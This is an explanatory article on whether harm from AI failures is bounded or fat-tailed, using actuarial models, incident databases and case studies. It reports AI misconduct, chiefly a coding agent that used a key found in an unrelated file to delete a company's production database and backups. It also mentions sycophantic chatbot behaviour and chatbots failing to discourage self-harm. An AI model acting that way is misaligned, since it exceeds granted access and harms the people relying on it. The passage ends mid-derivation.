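# Whether the harm from AI failures stays bounded or becomes fat-tailed as systems gain agency

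## What bounded, thin-tailed and fat-tailed harm mean

The harm from AI failures varies in size, and analysts describe this variation with a severity distribution, which gives the chance that one incident causes more than a given amount of harm. Insurers do the same for fires and floods. Most failures of chatbots, which produce text for a person to read, have caused little harm. Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools such as code, logins and payment services. Whether their failures follow the same pattern depends on how quickly large losses become rare and whether anything limits their size.

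In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Wrong advice about a refund can hardly cost a passenger more than the fare, which here was 1,630.36 dollars for two flights.

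In the other case, from April 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a credential problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds, and that the founder described 30 hours of chaos before Railway restored the data from copies it kept elsewhere. The damage was limited only by what the key gave access to and what Railway happened to have stored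 offsite.

### How often, how large, and counted by what

"AI failures are getting worse" can mean that there are more of them or that each one does more harm, and actuaries keep these apart. In the collective risk model, a standard insurance model that Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, use as one of their settings, the total loss over a period is

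$$T = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_N,$$

where $N$ is the number of losses and each $X_i$ is the size of one. As long as the sizes have a finite average and do not depend on $N$, the average total is the average number times the average size. An airline that puts its chatbot in front of ten times as many customers raises $N$ tenfold and leaves the distribution of $X$ where it was. Replacing a chatbot with an agent could do something odder: it could lower $N$, because the newer system makes fewer mistakes, and at the same time stretch the upper end of $X$. Error rates would improve while the worst case got worse. Whether harm is bounded or fat-tailed is a question about $X$ only.

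Whether harm is bounded, thin-tailed or fat-tailed also depends on what counts as one $X$. A failure is one wrong output or action by one running copy of an AI system. An incident is all the harm that follows from one originating fault. The PocketOS deletion was one failure, a single call to Railway. It also disrupted the car-rental firms that depended on PocketOS, but the AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, lists it as one incident (number 1469). A register with one entry per affected business would show the same event as several smaller losses.

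Whether harm is bounded or fat-tailed can depend on whether it is measured per failure or per incident. Suppose that a wrong refund answer costs a passenger at most 1,000 dollars, and that a chatbot gives it to $K$ passengers before anyone notices. Harm per failure is bounded at 1,000 dollars, but harm per incident, which includes all $K$ failures, can reach $1{,}000 \times K$ dollars, and its upper tail is essentially the upper tail of $K$. If $K$ is usually ten and very occasionally ten million, no single failure is ever large, but some incidents are enormous. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) points out a similar problem in reinsurance. Contracts nearly always carry a maximum claim, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and their sum has a much higher maximum than any one of them. The incident is the better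 unit for assessing the risk of catastrophe, because measuring harm per failure can miss the catastrophe altogether.

Even with the unit settled, severity figures are less certain than they look. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss", but Leib reports that the provider and the founder both confirmed the data was recovered. A 30-hour outage and the permanent loss of three months of reservations are very different harms.

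### Four words for the end of a distribution

The survival function $S(x) = P(X > x)$ is the chance that the harm $X$ from one incident exceeds $x$. The definitions of bounded, thin-tailed and fat-tailed harm all describe how $S(x)$ behaves for large $x$.

- Severity is *bounded* if there is a finite $H$ with $S(H) = 0$. No incident can exceed $H$.
- It is *thin-tailed* if $S(x) \le C e^{-\lambda x}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $\lambda$, so that large losses become rare at least exponentially fast.
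- It is *heavy-tailed* if no such constants exist, however small one makes $\lambda$.
- It is *fat-tailed* if $S(x) = L(x)/x^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 0$, where $L$ changes so slowly that $L(tx)/L(x)$ tends to 1 for every fixed $t > 0$. The chance of exceeding $x$ then falls roughly as a power of $x$.

Every fat-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but some heavy-tailed distributions are not fat-tailed. Usage in the literature is inconsistent. Some authors treat the two terms as synonyms, and some call the lognormal fat-tailed. Any bounded severity is technically thin-tailed, since a function that reaches zero lies under some exponential, and this causes a lot of confusion later.

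Three textbook distributions make the differences visible. The exponential, with mean $m$, has

$$S(x) = e^{-x/m}.$$

Every further $m$ dollars cuts the remaining chance to about 37 percent of what it was, so a loss of ten times the mean already has a chance of only 1 in 22,000. The lognormal describes a loss whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, as happens when many independent factors multiply:

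$$S(x) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln x - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. It is heavy-tailed without being fat-tailed. The Pareto is the plainest fat-tailed case:

$$S(x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest possible loss. Doubling $x$ multiplies the chance by $2^{-\alpha}$, and it does so at a hundred dollars and at a hundred million alike. There is no size at which the tail begins to give out.

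The power $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, and a lower $\alpha$ means a fatter tail. It also determines which averages are finite. The average of $X^n$ equals the integral of $n x^{n-1} S(x)$, and for a Pareto the integrand falls like $x^{n-1-\alpha}$, so the integral is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than $n$. The variance is therefore infinite when $\alpha$ is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or less. For the exponential and the lognormal, the average of $X^n$ is finite for every $n$. When the mean is infinite, the average of the losses so far never settles, because every so often a new loss is large enough to pull it up again.

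Such exponents have been estimated from data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates: 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and losses from nuclear power accidents, 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses across eight business lines of banks, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. None of these estimates measures AI failures. Cyber risk is perhaps the closest comparison, since an agent with a login can do many of the things an intruder with a login can do, but this is only an analogy. The estimates also come from finite records, which always have a finite average, so the records cannot directly show an infinite mean.

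One formula covers the whole range. The generalised Pareto distribution has

$$S(x) = \left(1 + \xi \frac{x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

with a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\xi$. If $\xi$ is negative, the distribution stops at $-\beta/\xi$ and severity is bounded. As $\xi$ goes to zero the formula turns into the exponential. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent $1/\xi$. The family matters because of a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan: for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow approximately this formula, whatever the body of the distribution looks like.

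### One loss that makes the total

Heavy tails change how a bad year comes about. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this with two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000.

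Probabilists call this the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, give the standard form for $n$ independent losses with the same distribution:

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n > x) \approx P(\max\{X_1, \dots, X_n\} > x) \approx n\,S(x) \quad \text{for large } x.$$

When the sum of the losses exceeds a very high threshold, the largest single loss almost always exceeds it too. This holds for practically all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, including the lognormal, so it does not require an infinite mean or variance.

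The reason can be shown with two losses, which can reach a large total $x$ in two main ways: one loss is about $x$, or both are about $x/2$. With a Pareto tail, the chance of the single loss falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ and the chance of the pair as $x^{-2\alpha}$, so for large $x$ the pair hardly matters. With a bell curve, the pair is far more likely. Taleb's book puts the joint probability of two deviations of three standard deviations each at about 1.8 in a million, and the probability of one deviation of six at about 1 in a billion. The exponential is the boundary case, because with mean $m$ the chance of the pair, $e^{-x/2m}$ times itself, exactly equals the chance of the single loss, $e^{-x/m}$. But a total can be split between two losses in many ways, which makes a combination more likely than a single large loss. For two exponential losses with a mean of 10 dollars each, a total above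 200 dollars arises about nine times in ten without either loss reaching 200 by itself.

The principle holds only if the losses don't depend on each other too strongly. If two losses are always equal, each makes up half of any large total, and the principle fails. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how strong the dependence can be before this happens. The condition matters for software because many copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day, which is much like the case of equal losses. Counting losses by incident mostly solves this problem, because a shared fault then adds one term to the sum instead of thousands.

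### A billion decisions at ten dollars each

Suppose two AI systems each make a billion decisions, with an average harm of 10 dollars per decision, so each has an expected total harm of 10 billion dollars. (A real system would cause no harm in most decisions, but ignoring that simplifies the arithmetic.) The harm per decision follows an exponential distribution in the first system and a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.1$ in the second. For the Pareto distribution to have the same mean, its smallest loss must be about 91 cents.

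How large is the worst decision? A handy measure is the level that one decision in a billion exceeds on average, the $x$ at which $10^9 \times S(x) = 1$. The actual maximum comes out above that level in about 63 percent of runs. For the exponential,

$$x = 10 \times \ln(10^9) \approx 207 \text{ dollars},$$

and for the Pareto,

$$x = 0.909 \times (10^9)^{1/1.1} \approx 138 \text{ million dollars}.$$

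The table adds a lognormal with the same mean and $\sigma = 2$, to show what lies in between.

| Distribution (mean 10 dollars) | Median harm | Decisions above 1,000 dollars | Decisions above 1 million dollars | Typical largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.93 | none | none | 207 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1.35 | about 479,000 | almost certainly none | about 219,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 1.71 | about 451,000 | about 226 | about 138 million |

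On an ordinary day the Pareto system looks safer. Its median harm is a quarter of the exponential system's, and only 7 percent of its decisions cost more than 10 dollars, compared with 37 percent for the exponential system. The exponential system's harm is more likely to exceed any threshold between about 1 dollar and about 42 dollars. Someone who tested both systems on a few dozen decisions and compared the typical results would probably choose the wrong one. The lognormal and the Pareto are hard to tell apart even at 1,000 dollars, which suggests that estimating a tail from data is difficult.

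Doubling the number of decisions adds about 7 dollars to the worst exponential loss but multiplies the worst Pareto loss by 1.88. Of the Pareto system's mean loss of 10 dollars, about 1.52 dollars comes from losses above 138 million dollars, and a run of a billion decisions may well contain none that large. Most such runs would therefore have an average below the true mean, so an analyst with a billion observations would still tend to underestimate the harm.

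### Ceilings in a finite world

One objection is that real losses can't strictly follow a power law. A Pareto distribution gives some chance to a loss of any size, but there is only so much money in the world and only so many people. Real severities therefore have a ceiling, which makes their mean and variance finite.

Taleb and Cirillo acknowledge that a variable with an upper limit does not, strictly speaking, belong in the power-law class. They note that a war cannot kill more than the world's population, a firm cannot lose more than its capitalisation, and the energy of an earthquake limits its harm. But they argue that the limit helps little when it is far above the losses seen so far. Let $H$ be the limit and $M$ the largest loss recorded. If $M$ is far below $H$, the bounded distribution and the unbounded power law are practically the same over the range of those losses, and differ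 appreciably only near $H$. An analyst who fits the record could easily estimate an exponent below 1, which implies an infinite mean, for a quantity whose mean is certainly finite.

The example shows how little a ceiling can change. Put a cap of 1 million dollars on each decision of the Pareto system, so that any larger loss stops at exactly 1 million. The mean becomes

$$\theta + \int_{\theta}^{H} \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = 0.909 + \frac{0.909}{0.1}\left(1 - \left(\frac{0.909}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{0.1}\right) \approx 7.7 \text{ dollars}.$$

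Capping losses at 1 million leaves nearly four fifths of the average harm. Removing losses above 1 million altogether changes the average only slightly, to about 7.5. Other caps give the following results.

| Ceiling on one loss (dollars) | Mean harm per decision | Largest harm in a billion decisions | Decisions that reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0 | typically 138 million | – |
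| 1 billion | 8.9 | typically 138 million | usually none |
| 1 million | 7.7 | 1 million | about 226 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 1,000 | about 451,000 |

With the ceiling at $1 billion, roughly nine runs in ten contain no loss that reaches it, and in those runs the capped and uncapped systems produce identical records, so knowing that severity is bounded is of almost no use. Lowering the ceiling to $1 million shrinks the worst loss by a factor of more than a hundred, but it is still nearly 5,000 times the worst loss of the exponential system. The definitions above class both of these systems as thin-tailed, one because it has a ceiling and the other because it is exponential, even though the difference between them would matter to anyone who had to pay for the damage.

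Exact results point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues considered a portfolio of losses so fat-tailed that their mean is infinite, and capped each loss separately. For any total up to the smallest cap, with each cap weighted by its loss's share of the portfolio, the chance of exceeding that total is exactly the same as without caps. This is because a loss large enough to reach its cap already brings the total to that level by itself. Vezzani and colleagues studied a physical version, a particle that moves in random jumps at a fixed speed and so cannot travel farther than its speed multiplied by the elapsed time. The single longest jump accounts for the rare long distances up to that limit.

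When the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, the expected loss depends heavily on the cap. With a smallest loss of 1 dollar and $\alpha = 0.65$, the middle of the range that Chen and Wang give for cyber losses, the mean is about 360 dollars if losses are capped at 1 million dollars and about 4,000 dollars if they are capped at 1 billion. Without a cap, the mean is infinite. So even if we know that severity is bounded, we know very little about the expected harm until we know the bound.

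Harm from AI failures can therefore easily be both bounded and fat-tailed, so it is more useful to ask whether the ceiling lies below or above the losses that matter. For the bereavement fare, the ceiling was the price of two flights, well below anything that could trouble an airline. For a coding agent with a key to a company's live database, the ceiling may be the value of everything the key gives access to, plus whatever the company's customers lose in the meantime. Which losses matter depends on who bears them. A loss of 1 million dollars might bankrupt a small software firm but go unnoticed at a large cloud provider, so any answer has to specify a sum of money or a number of deaths, and who would bear the loss.

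## Why chatbot failures have done limited damage, and the exceptions

The usual argument that chatbots can do only limited harm is that they only produce text, which has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. Each conversation reaches one person. That person or somebody nearby can notice an error, and people can undo much of what they do on bad advice. On this view, the harm from one failure is limited to what one reader can suffer or do to others.

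Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares fits every step: Jake Moffatt acted on it, discovered the error and won compensation. As an inequality, the argument puts a ceiling on the severity $X$ of an incident:

$$X \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} (l_i + d_i).$$

Here $K$ is the number of people who read the faulty text, $l_i$ is the most that reader $i$ can lose by acting on it, and $d_i$ is the most harm that reader $i$ can do to others with it. For Moffatt, $K$ was 1, $l$ was the price of the flights and $d$ was practically zero. The sum is always finite, so severity is always bounded, but the bound is only reassuring if $K$, $l_i$ and $d_i$ are all small. It becomes large when a reader could die, when many people read the same false statement, or when a reader can use the text to hurt others. Each of these has happened or worries researchers.

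### The reader as a check

A reader who spots an error prevents an incident. If readers catch nine errors in ten whatever the stakes, harmful incidents become a tenth as frequent, but the distribution of their severity stays the same. Checking thins the tail of that distribution only if people check more carefully when more is at stake. They often do, and most people double-check advice about selling a house. But skilled readers with a lot to lose still miss errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites a New York Times article in which a leading law firm blamed errors in a court filing on AI hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

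Readers can't lose more than they have, which also limits the harm from a bad answer. This limit is weak for money because wealth is itself fat-tailed (Taleb's contrast with height in the previous section). The same bad investment advice might cost a student a few hundred dollars and a company treasurer a few hundred million. The argument that harm is bounded works best where the service keeps the stakes low, as an airline's fare desk does. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limit, since anyone can ask it about anything.

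### Deaths linked to chatbots

Between 2024 and 2026, several news stories reported the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the wrongful-death suits that followed, which allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. Trout and colleagues cite reports of an eighth such suit against OpenAI and of one against Google over its Gemini chatbot. It is hard to establish what part a conversation played in a suicide.

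If the allegations are even partly right, they involve harm that nobody can reverse, and they undermine the assumption that someone will notice the error. A person in crisis is badly placed to judge whether a reply is harmful, and in a private conversation nobody else sees it. Mengesha and colleagues mention that models differ in how far their responses deteriorate over long conversations, so the failure can be a gradual decline in which no single reply stands out as wrong.

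Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate how often chatbots fail in this way. They started from OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to their estimate of American users of all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate how often the reply was undesirable: about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. On these assumptions, chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That is an increase of two thirds, even though the share of these conversations with an undesirable reply fell from 60 percent to about 33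 percent.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it called challenging, so applying the rates to every conversation probably overstates the harm. ChatGPT's users may also differ from users of the companion apps popular with teenagers. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the number of conversations, their simulation gave only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

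Public databases, by contrast, contain only a few cases. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's collection, Mengesha and colleagues found one suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. The databases surely miss many cases, but the vast majority of those millions of conversations clearly did not end in a death. The number of deaths per conversation is nearly always zero and very rarely one or two, so the severity distribution is tightly bounded.

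Chatbot harm looks different when measured per incident. A model's tendency to go along with a distressed user is a single fault present in every conversation it has, much as an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter all its users at once. Deaths that result from such a fault belong to one incident, even if they occur months apart and in different families. Their number depends on how many vulnerable people use the model before the developer corrects the fault.

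### One false statement, many readers

Google's search engine shows AI-written answers to anyone who searches. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over fabricated claims in those answers, which according to Trout and colleagues cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The lawsuit alone does not prove the loss, and the sum may shrink in court. The feature is not a chatbot, but it also produces text that a person reads.

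In a case like this, readers are a weak check on the error because they lose almost nothing by believing it. A customer who sees a damaging claim about an installer can sensibly choose a different installer, and has no reason to check whether the claim was true. The loss falls on the installer, which took no part in the searches and may learn of the error only from the customers it loses. In the inequality above, $d_i$ is one contract and $K$ is the number of customers put off.

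The size of the company and the number of people who look up a solar installer in Minnesota limited the damage to tens of millions, if that figure is right. The fact that the system only produced text did not limit it. A false statement about a large bank or a common medicine would have far more readers, and each of them could do more damage by acting on it.

### Dangerous knowledge

A chatbot can also fail by giving a correct answer to someone who should not have it. The harm is then limited by what the reader is able to do, which depends on skill, equipment, money and patience as well as information. Most people who wanted to make a biological weapon could not, and the worry is that a chatbot might supply what they lack.

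*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. 76 participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so this group faced fewer obstacles than the public does.

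Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This difference, the trial's primary result, was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). But because only nine people succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

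Some other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without them (P = 0.059), and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. An unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models did badly at molecular cloning, often suggesting wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

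Help of this kind multiplies the chance that a malicious novice succeeds. A factor of 1.4, or even 2.6, raises the far end of the survival function by that factor but does not change the tail exponent. The maximum harm depends on what a person who succeeds can then do, which Hong and colleagues did not set out to measure. They also studied beginners, four fifths of them undergraduates. A trained virologist who lacks one piece of information starts from a much higher capacity, so an average over 153 novices does not show how much a chatbot would help such a person.

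The trial also tested only models from mid-2025, and developers have been more cautious about some newer ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Trout and colleagues report that the company restricted access at first to give defenders time to repair their systems before a wider release. That decision concerned computer security, so it is not evidence about biology. The argument that harm is limited by the reader's skill also doesn't cover a model that can exploit flaws by itself.

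### What the incident databases record

Most data on the severity of AI failures comes from collections of news reports. One of these, the AI Incident Database, contained more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). The database covers self-driving cars, faked videos and biased algorithms as well as chatbots. After reviewing more than 200 of these incidents, Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. Harm has therefore depended a great deal on the setting in which people use a system.

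The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from this database and rates their severity from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. In June 2026 it held 1,498 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 incidents (78 percent) had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 (0.7 percent) had a rating of 5. Fat-tailed losses also produce many small harms and few large ones, so these counts do not show that harm is bounded. In the Pareto example of the previous section, 93 percent of decisions cost 10 dollars or less.

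Giudici and colleagues also computed Gini indices, a family of measures best known for describing income inequality. They had only ratings for the incidents, not dollar losses, so they measured how unevenly the incidents were spread over the five positive ratings. A high index here means that incidents are concentrated at one rating, whether high or low. With dollar losses, a high index would have meant that a few incidents accounted for most of the harm, as happens with a heavy tail.

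The table compares this index with another of their measures, which is higher when more incidents have high ratings for direct harm.

| Kind of harm | Direct severity score | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The two columns run in opposite directions. Environmental harm has the highest concentration and the lowest severity, and the formula for the index shows why. Suppose every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. One of the five ratings would then hold all the incidents, at five times the average count, and the other four would hold none. Of the 25 ordered pairs of ratings, 8 would differ, each by a distance of $5\sqrt{3}$ across the three kinds of rating, and the index would be

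$$\frac{8 \times 5\sqrt{3}}{2 \times 3 \times 5^2} \approx 0.462.$$

The figure for environmental harm, 0.461, almost exactly matches this case, and its severity score is the lowest in the table. Nearly all the incidents have the same low rating, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher index does not mean greater severity. They also suggest that the index could help in deciding which harms to tackle first, but these low ratings make environmental harm seem an odd place to start.

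Severity ratings can also measure the wrong thing. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025, using a four-level rating of impact on national security. They had no better measure available and recognise that this one is a poor proxy for physical harm. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so 96 percent were in the two lowest levels. Yet they include known deaths, among them a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and the death caused by an Uber test car in 2018. Allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, by contrast, were rated substantial.

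Abraham and colleagues gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, so the worst possible incident counts only 50 times as much as a negligible one. The 75 incidents add up to 180 points. Rating just those two deaths as severe would have raised that total by more than half.

Even perfect ratings on a five-point scale could not show whether harm has a fat tail, because the top rating covers every loss above some threshold. A loss just over the threshold and one a million times larger both get a 5, so the number of 5s shows how often losses exceed the threshold, but not by how much. If a 5 meant "more than 1,000 dollars", the lognormal and Pareto systems in the earlier example would look much the same, although the Pareto system's typical worst loss was about 600 times as large. Likewise, the ten incidents with the top rating for financial harm could be ten similar losses, or nine modest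 ones and one larger than the other 1,497 incidents combined.

The way incidents get into the databases also distorts the record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, which allowed Abraham and colleagues to check the news-based record. Monthly counts in the two sources were only weakly correlated (0.12). When Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the news-based record went up because the suspension attracted so much coverage. News coverage favours dramatic cases, which makes the recorded tail look heavier than the real one. Some companies also keep quiet about expensive mistakes, which makes the tail look lighter, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

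Hoffmann points out that some entries combine several related cases into one story. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in the AI Incident Database, and got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Plotting severity per entry from these figures would show an extreme tail that came entirely from how journalists had grouped the cases.

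### Fewer incidents per use, larger claims

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming more reliable by comparing incidents with usage, much as road-safety statistics count deaths per mile driven. Their incident index combines news-reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic such as removed content and banned accounts. Their usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew about 3.8-fold and usage about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent.

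The fall persists if one leaves out any single data series, and in 35 of the 36 cases if one leaves out two. But there are only three annual points, several series have no figures for 2023, and the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that the companies blocked. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by an eighth. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and also that the ratio measures only how often incidents happen, not how losses are distributed.

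They argue that the worst losses are growing. Their examples are the Air Canada refund in 2022, Wolf River Electric's lost contracts in 2025, and the wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They conclude that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if nobody tries to control the largest ones.

The worst loss should grow somewhat even if the distribution of severity stays the same, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, four times as many incidents make the typical worst loss about 3.5 times as large. With an exponent of 0.65, in the range estimated for cyber losses, it becomes about 8 times as large. The increase from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions is a factor of more than 10,000, so more incidents alone could not explain it if these really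 were the worst losses of their years.

Air Canada's refund was not the worst AI failure of its time, since people had already died in crashes involving automated driving in 2016 and 2018. It became famous because it was absurd and set a legal example. Comparing it with Wolf River Electric, another well-known case, gives little indication of how the maximum harm has changed. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements in the death suits because the defendants are rich and many of the dead were young. Both factors make a death more expensive for an AI company now, but the severity of one death, measured in lives, has not changed.

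Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and analyzed the incident and usage data. The company benefits from both halves of the argument, because a falling incident rate makes agents look insurable and a rising worst case makes insurance look necessary. The figures are still worth considering, since they come with a detailed account of their flaws, but the claim about the largest losses rests on a few lawsuits, most of which concern text that a person read.

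## How tool access raises the damage one error can do

Jake Moffatt lost money because he believed a wrong sentence and bought tickets. With an agent, an error can cause harm without a person acting on it. The model still produces text, but the software around it turns some of that text into commands and passes them to a tool, such as a browser, a bank account or a program that manages databases. The tool checks whether the command comes with a valid credential (a password or digital key), but not whether the reasoning behind it was sound, and then carries it out at once.

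"This database is only a test copy" does little harm as a false statement in a chat window, where the user can reply that it isn't. An agent with the right key can act on the same false statement by deleting the database. The mistake is the same in both cases, and the loss depends on what the key opens. As a formula, the severity of the incident is

$$X = V \times D \times U.$$

Here $V$ is the total value of everything the agent can alter, delete, spend or disclose. $D$ is the fraction of that value that the failure damages, and $U$ is the fraction of the damage that nobody can restore, including outage and repair costs. If an agent can reach data worth 10 million dollars and damages a fifth of it, and backups restore all but 5 percent of the damage, the loss is 100,000 dollars.

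Because the three factors multiply, one small factor is enough to keep an incident small. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left it unusable. $D$ was close to 1, but $V$ was one computer. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on computer security, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. $U$ was 1, but only a place in a gym class was at stake.

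Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, meaning more tools than a task needs, among the causes of incidents. The extra tools increase $V$ without making the agent more useful. $V$ can also exceed what anyone meant to grant. The PocketOS agent found its key in an unrelated file, so a firm that counts only the permissions it assigned will underestimate what its agents can reach.

### Fewer errors, larger losses

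Suppose a support chatbot makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 requests, at an average cost of 500 dollars. The company replaces it with an agent that can change customers' accounts directly. The agent errs once in 10,000 requests, but its average mistake costs 50,000 dollars. Over a million requests, the chatbot causes about 1,000 losses totaling 500,000 dollars, and the agent causes about 100 losses totaling 5 million dollars. The total harm is ten times as large even though the agent makes 90 percent fewer errors. To do no more harm than the chatbot, the agent could err at most once in 100,000 requests.

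The error rate affects only $N$, the number of losses. Developers can measure the error rate before they release a model, but they can't measure $V$ in the same way, because it depends on who installs the agent and which credentials they give it. The error rate and $V$ are probably linked, since a firm that sees its agent make fewer mistakes has a good reason to give it more access.

### A tail inherited from firm sizes

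$V$, the value within an agent's reach, varies enormously across deployments. In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), Robert Axtell used data on all tax-paying U.S. firms and found that the chance of a firm being larger than a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. This is a power law with an exponent of about 1. If $V$ follows the same law, losses from agent failures will have the same heavy tail, even if the failures themselves are ordinary.

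To see why, combine $D$ and $U$ into a single share lost, $Y = D \times U$. It lies between 0 and 1, so it is bounded and therefore thin-tailed. A failure that destroys a share $y$ costs more than $x$ only if $V$ is greater than $x/y$. If $V$ has a Pareto distribution with smallest value $\theta$ and exponent $\alpha$, the chance of this is

$$P(V > x/y) = \left(\frac{\theta y}{x}\right)^{\alpha} = y^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge \theta.$$

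Averaging over the possible values of $Y$, and assuming that $Y$ is independent of $V$, gives

$$P(X > x) = E[Y^{\alpha}] \times P(V > x),$$

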